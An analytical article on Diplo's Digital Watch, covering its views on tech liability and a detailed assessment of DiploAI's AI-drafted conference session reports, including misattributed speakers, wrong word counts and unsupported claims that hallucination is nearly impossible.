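One of Diplo's firmest views is that technology companies should be liable like any other business. The February essay in issue 107 starts from 8 February 1996, when the activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments and President Clinton signed the law that shields US internet platforms from liability for what their users post. Digital Watch argued that cyberspace has never been a separate place, since every message or AI query is a physical event in cables and servers on some state's territory. The shield helped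 small companies to grow, but it now protects some of the richest firms in history, and AI developers often rely on similar defences. The essay concludes that whoever designs, deploys and profits from a system should answer for its foreseeable effects, and that "the age of legal exceptionalism should end". In May, weekly 262, a news digest, echoed this demand in its headline, "The age of tech exceptionalism is ending".

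Diplo is also wary of companies that design public policy. In April Digital Watch compared a set of propositions by two executives of the defence software company Palantir with an OpenAI paper on industrial policy. It summarised both at length and acknowledged that OpenAI had called for democratic debate. It then used a partisan label, writing that "tech oligarchs" were now shaping political and social orders. But its proposal was an ordinary rule against conflicts of interest, that companies with large public contracts should not originate the rules for their own business.

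The same issue contains a more careful argument about Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. Digital Watch credited Anthropic with restraint but observed that one company's restraint cannot bind its competitors. No law had required Anthropic to notify governments about the model, and no independent technical authority had examined it beforehand.

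Kurbalija's views appear most fully in the article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI, which Digital Watch adapted from his analysis. He welcomed the letter as an antidote to the belief that nobody can stop or slow the AI race. He also endorsed its argument that the people affected by AI should be able to shape and correct the systems, instead of being consulted after others have set the rules. He sees this as an echo of the internet governance tradition in which companies, civil society and engineers take part alongside states. The article contains no objection to the letter. Elsewhere he has argued that everyone involved in AI governance should understand the technology well enough to question what they are told, though they don't need to learn to program.

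Diplo develops AI tools of its own, which gives it its most direct stake in the case for locally built AI. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April because the draft cited sources that didn't exist, probably invented by a language model. In an article that doesn't mention Diplo's tools, Digital Watch argued that general-purpose models give vague answers to legal questions, confuse jurisdictions and usually can't point to the exact sentence of a law. It recommended "institutional AI", grounded in an organisation's own knowledge, and better training for policymakers. A tool that linked every claim to a real document might well have helped. But the South African minister blamed a failure to check the references, which officials could have done without any new system.

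## Session reports written with AI

The Observatory publishes summaries of conference sessions while an event is still running, which it calls just-in-time reporting. An AI system that Diplo calls DiploAI drafts the summaries and covers far more sessions than note-takers could. But it sometimes credits one speaker with another's words, and who said what is often the main thing a diplomat has to report.

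### From note-takers to DiploAI

Diplo began reporting on the IGF at its first meeting in 2006, Kurbalija recalled in a session recorded in Digital Watch's *IGF's knowledge unlocked* (2023). The Observatory's own coverage began in 2015, according to Digital Watch's *IGF 2024* (2024). For most of this time, people attended the sessions, took notes and wrote the reports by hand. Diplo has also reported from the UN General Assembly every year since 2017, going by the count in Digital Watch's *UNGA79* (2024).

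DiploAI first appeared at the IGF in Kyoto in October 2023. Digital Watch's first daily bulletin, *IGF 2023* (2023), presented it as half of a "hybrid system" with Diplo's human experts. Kurbalija told a session in Kyoto that Diplo had trained the system on its earlier reports and that a team in Belgrade was running it, according to captions published by the Internet Governance Forum. For almost every session, readers could compare a summary by experts with a report drafted by AI.

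By the next IGF, in Riyadh in December 2024, Andrijana Gavrilović of Diplo described note-taking as something she used to do. The reports had also grown, with the first bulletin from Riyadh, Digital Watch's *IGF 2024* (2024), announcing lists of agreements, disagreements and takeaways. For IGF 2025 in Lillestrøm, Norway, Diplo worked with the IGF Secretariat and the Norwegian government to ask participants which topics mattered to them and send them updates on those topics. Digital Watch's *IGF 2025 Highlights by DiploAI and experts* (2025) calls these updates "expert-verified" but describes the session summaries only as "AI-powered".

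The Observatory now uses the system well beyond the IGF. Two versions of its index page, Digital Watch's *Just-in-time reporting with a human-AI edge*, list these events among others:

- the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, and again in January 2026, with 50 session reports;
- a UN working group on cybersecurity in New York in February 2025;
- EuroDIG, the European counterpart of the IGF, and the West African IGF, both in May 2025;
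- the UN General Assembly's high-level meeting on the WSIS review in December 2025;
- the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Reports on the Global Dialogue followed in July 2026. The pages for two October 2025 meetings of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, are locked to the public.

### How DiploAI produces a report

Gavrilović, Kurbalija and Sorina Teleanu, Diplo's director of knowledge, explained the procedure at a demonstration in Riyadh. Captions of the demonstration are in the Internet Governance Forum's *Leveraging AI Tools to Explore IGF Knowledge* (2024).

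1. Diplo records the session and keeps the video in its own archive.
2. AI turns the recording into a transcript in 20 to 30 minutes. A typical transcript has 17 or 18 pages, and some have 30.
3. Staff mark where each speaker starts and stops, and add the name.
4. A language model condenses the transcript into a report of about 1,000 words.
5. The model also lists each speaker's main arguments, the points on which speakers agreed, partly agreed or disagreed, the most thought-provoking comments, and questions for later discussion.
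6. The system draws a knowledge graph, a map with speakers and topics as points and lines showing who spoke about what and who agreed with whom. It then joins the graphs of single sessions into one for the day and, at the end, one for the whole event.
7. Staff and AI together write a digest of the day, which subscribers receive the next morning. Gavrilović, Teleanu and Kurbalija choose points to highlight.
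8. A chatbot answers questions about the event and points to the source of each answer.

Kurbalija gave two reasons for the last feature: it shows readers what an answer is based on, and it credits the people whose ideas the system uses.

AI makes reporting much faster. Without it, a reporter sat through a 90-minute session and then wrote for two hours. Three sessions took ten and a half hours, more than the "nine hours at least" that Gavrilović mentioned. By the third report, she said, the writers were losing coherence, and when editors asked what a sentence meant, they sometimes could not remember. A reporter could therefore cover at most three sessions a day, and probably only two to do good work.

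DiploAI can produce 50 reports a day. If a reporter can write three a day, the same output would take 17 reporters, equal to a third of Diplo's 51 staff. On the day of the demonstration, DiploAI covered 60 sessions, according to Digital Watch's *IGF Daily Summary for Tuesday, 17 December 2024* (2024), which would have taken 20 reporters. These figures somewhat overstate the saving because people still have to mark the speakers. The team did not say how long that takes, but if it took 15 minutes a session, 50 sessions would need more than 12 hours of work.

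The delay before publication is also unclear. In Kyoto, Kurbalija expected a finished report within about half an hour of a session's end. In Riyadh, Gavrilović said the transcript alone takes 20 to 30 minutes, so the report must take longer.

### One session in two transcripts

On the afternoon of the demonstration, Teleanu moderated a 75-minute session of the Policy Network on AI, a volunteer group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) that writes a yearly report on AI governance. Digital Watch's *Main Session* (2024) is DiploAI's account of the session. The IGF's *AI Governance We Want* (2024) contains the official captions, which a person typed as the session took place.

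DiploAI got the outline right. It named the four themes (liability, the environment, interoperability and labour) and correctly reported that Anita Gurumurthy of the Indian group IT for Change wanted liability rules to cover operators of AI systems as well as producers. It also included a Saudi official's forecast that data centres would need 63 gigawatts of power by 2030, up from seven, and an audience question about how anyone could govern AI without defining it.

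Elsewhere the two versions differ.

| Point | Official captions | DiploAI |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a binding treaty on AI | Jimena Viveros, member of a UN advisory body on AI | Brando Benifei, member of the European Parliament |
| AI as a tool for healthcare, education and agriculture | Yves Iradukunda, Rwandan ICT ministry | Mutaz Ghuni, Saudi communications ministry |
| Length of Iradukunda's remarks | A long speech and a closing comment | 0 words |
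| IGF at which the network originated | 2022 | 2020 |
| Who leads the push against limits on interoperability | The US | The EU |
| Aside about not "picking on Elon Musk and Tesla" | Included | Missing |

The first error, which attributes Viveros's words to Benifei, is the worst because Benifei was one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU AI Act. A diplomat who relied on the DiploAI transcript could have told a ministry that Benifei considered a binding treaty the only way forward, which would have been news. The transcript also attributes to him Viveros's dismissal of voluntary reporting and industry self-regulation as ineffective. The two passages total about 600 words, enough to distort the word counts. DiploAI lists 1,909 words for Benifei and 842 for Viveros, but she spoke slightly more than he did.

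DiploAI does not list the treaty under either speaker's arguments and mentions it only among the unresolved issues, without naming it. The summary and analysis also omit Viveros's remark that the network had deliberately left criminal responsibility out of its report.

The software may have failed to count Iradukunda's words because his name in the transcript has a stray space before the colon. The model did process his speech, since it lists two of his arguments, but it attributed his point about healthcare, education and agriculture to Ghuni.

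The lists of agreements and disagreements, which Gavrilović presented as the more substantive part of the new reports, are the weakest part of this one. Benifei wanted regulators to define concrete uses of AI, while Ghuni wanted them to act early on some parts of the AI supply chain and wait for problems on others. DiploAI lists these remarks as both a similarity and a difference. It also records a disagreement over liability between Gurumurthy and Viveros, although Viveros was only adding the responsibility of states to what others had said. Finally, it attributes to Ghuni a warning about "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies pick the country with the weakest rules. That phrase came from an online question, and Ghuni was talking about investors who ask whether complying with one country's law is enough in another.

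Still, the official captions contain errors too. The captioner wrote "U.S." where the context shows that Benifei meant the EU, and replaced some of the volunteers' names with "(Listing names)". In another session that day, the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024) have "boto map AI" where Digital Watch's *Intelligent machines and society* (2024) correctly has "bottom-up AI". Gavrilović argued that an AI transcript is more complete because a captioner can't keep up with a fast speaker. That seems true on the whole, though DiploAI missed the aside about Musk.

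Human summaries also contain errors. Four named rapporteurs wrote the IGF Policy Network on AI's report on its session, *Policy Network on AI (PNAI) Session for IGF 2024* (2024). They included the point about criminal responsibility and recommended that the network take it up. But they reported that Benifei had compared AI to the spread of electricity or the internet, when he had said that the internet was the wrong comparison because AI would be more pervasive.

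One session is too small a sample to estimate an error rate, but names were still a problem the following spring. The DiploAI transcript in EuroDIG's *NRI-Assembly* (2025) first gives a Basque speaker's name as "Yuzo Valino", then as "Joshua Alinho" when he names himself a few lines later. It also writes EuroDIG as "UADIC".

### Is invented content "almost impossible"?

At the Riyadh demonstration, a woman from the Center for European Policy Analysis who gave her name as Anda asked how Diplo dealt with hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Kurbalija conceded that all language models hallucinate to some extent and said that diplomats should have the final say. But he argued that Diplo had minimized the problem by combining several techniques, and that with knowledge graphs hallucination was "almost impossible".

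Kurbalija's first technique is to set a low "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are. He acknowledged that this makes the answers overcautious and lowers their quality. It also does not prevent misreading, because a model that misreads a passage at a low temperature will make much the same mistake every time.

Retrieval-augmented generation does more, because the system searches a chosen set of documents for relevant paragraphs and requires one of about 12 language models to base its answer on them. This works well if the documents are reliable. For the Policy Network, Diplo built a chatbot that used only the group's report, over 100 pages that volunteers had written and proofread. The chatbot for a whole conference, however, draws on raw transcripts. If someone asked it who wanted a binding treaty on AI, it could retrieve the right passage but attribute it to Benifei,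 and a reader who followed the link would find the same mistake in the transcript. It is also unclear whether retrieval helps with the session reports themselves, since the model summarises a whole transcript rather than a few retrieved paragraphs.

Kurbalija also relied on human annotation. He said Diplo has collected half a million notes on texts over almost 25 years, many of them by people who were teaching or doing research. Such notes can explain what a term like "silence procedure" means in context, which general-purpose data labelling would not. But nobody has had time to annotate a speech that ended half an hour ago. The only thing the team described people adding at that stage is the speaker's name, and some of the names were wrong in the network's session.

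Kurbalija reasoned that a knowledge graph leaves little room for invention because it is logically structured. But the graph depends on a model's interpretation of the session. In Kyoto he explained that AI "codified" the discussion and that the graph showed how the speakers' arguments related to each other. In Riyadh he said that a language model went through the transcript to find the points of agreement. If the model misinterprets a speech, the graph will contain the error even if it is logically structured. A graph based on the lists from the network's session would show Benifei and Ghuni as both agreeing and disagreeing on the same point.

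Kurbalija may still be right about invention in the narrow sense. The serious errors in the report on the network's session involved things somebody in the room had actually said. His techniques don't prevent misattributing a real statement or misjudging how two statements relate. His evidence was also thin. He said he had not noticed any hallucinations and asked the audience to report them, but he gave no measured error rate.

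Errors can grow when one text summarises another. In Kyoto, Kurbalija said that Diplo had reported on the IGF since 2006 and was now using AI to do it. The DiploAI report put these two facts in consecutive sentences. Digital Watch's news item *IGF 2023 side event unlocks insights on AI's role in digital governance* (2023) then merged them, stating that Diplo had been documenting the forum "since 2006 using AI technology", which dates its use of AI 17 years too early.

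This matters for Diplo's plan to build a single chatbot on the transcripts of every IGF since 2006. The team has said the main difficulty is the quality of the old transcripts, which it cleans with software and by hand. An outside researcher would struggle to test the result. When a South Korean professor asked whether Diplo would publish its settings, Kurbalija promised to share details of the models. He also said everything Diplo did was based on open source, although he had just named OpenAI and Google's Gemini among its suppliers.

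### "Accurate transcripts" and the disclaimers

The Observatory promises "accurate transcripts of key discussions and events" on its index page for these reports, but the page for the Policy Network's session ends with a notice that "the accuracy of these resources cannot be guaranteed". In mid-2025, the index page itself contained both the promise and a warning about "potential errors" and misspelt names, which appeared at the start of the entry for a meeting on submarine cables.

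The notice is the more reliable of the two, but it understates the problem. Its only example of an error is a spelling mistake, which most readers can spot. They are much less likely to notice a fluent paragraph under the wrong name. The notice has also become easier to miss. It stood above the report on the 2023 page for the Kyoto side event, but on the 2024 page it comes at the end, after the full transcript and the analysis of every speaker. The IGF's captions also carry a warning that they are not an authoritative record, so anyone who needs an exact quotation should check the video.

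Checking has become easier since then. *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026), a Digital Watch report from the India AI Impact Summit, ends the sentences of its summary with bracketed numbers that apparently refer to passages in the transcript. A reader can therefore check a single claim, such as that UNESCO had to process 55,000 public comments on its AI ethics recommendation, without searching the whole text. The numbers would not help a reader spot a wrong name in the transcript itself.

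### Silence, and the case for the tool

Anda also asked how a system that works from transcripts would account for deliberate silence. She had worked for an EU delegation and knew that diplomats sometimes send a message by saying nothing.

Kurbalija admitted that AI couldn't interpret silence, at least not directly. He said AI depends on action, because it has nothing to process until people publish, comment or ask something. Diplo was "faking" an answer by presuming that anyone who did not complain agreed, which he called tricky. That presumption works under a formal silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline. In an ordinary debate, a delegation may keep quiet because it disagrees, has no instructions or doesn't care. Comparing a debate with a state's past speeches could at least show that the state had dropped a subject. Diplo has years of General Assembly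 coverage it could use for this, but Kurbalija did not suggest it.

He instead described a tool for another problem diplomats face, the square brackets that mark disputed wording in a draft. It would show how a text would read if negotiators accepted, for example, all the brackets proposed by EU member states. Software is better suited to this task because the disagreement is already written down.

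Eugenio Garcia of the Brazilian foreign ministry gave the warmest support, calling the tool a public service. As a young diplomat, he had found it annoying to sit in the General Assembly hall taking notes on speeches so that he could send his capital a summary by the end of the day. He invited Diplo to Brazil to show young diplomats how to use AI in their work. Kurbalija agreed that AI should take over the tasks people dislike and leave them more time to talk to each other.

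Kurbalija's best example was a search for allies. During the General Assembly, a diplomat could ask the system which leaders had mentioned both climate change and inclusiveness, then invite colleagues from those countries for coffee and ask whether the line reflected real policy or was just a speechwriter's addition. He knew of two cases of people using the tool this way. A mistake by DiploAI would do little harm here because the colleague could correct it, whereas a summary sent straight to a capital would not get that check.
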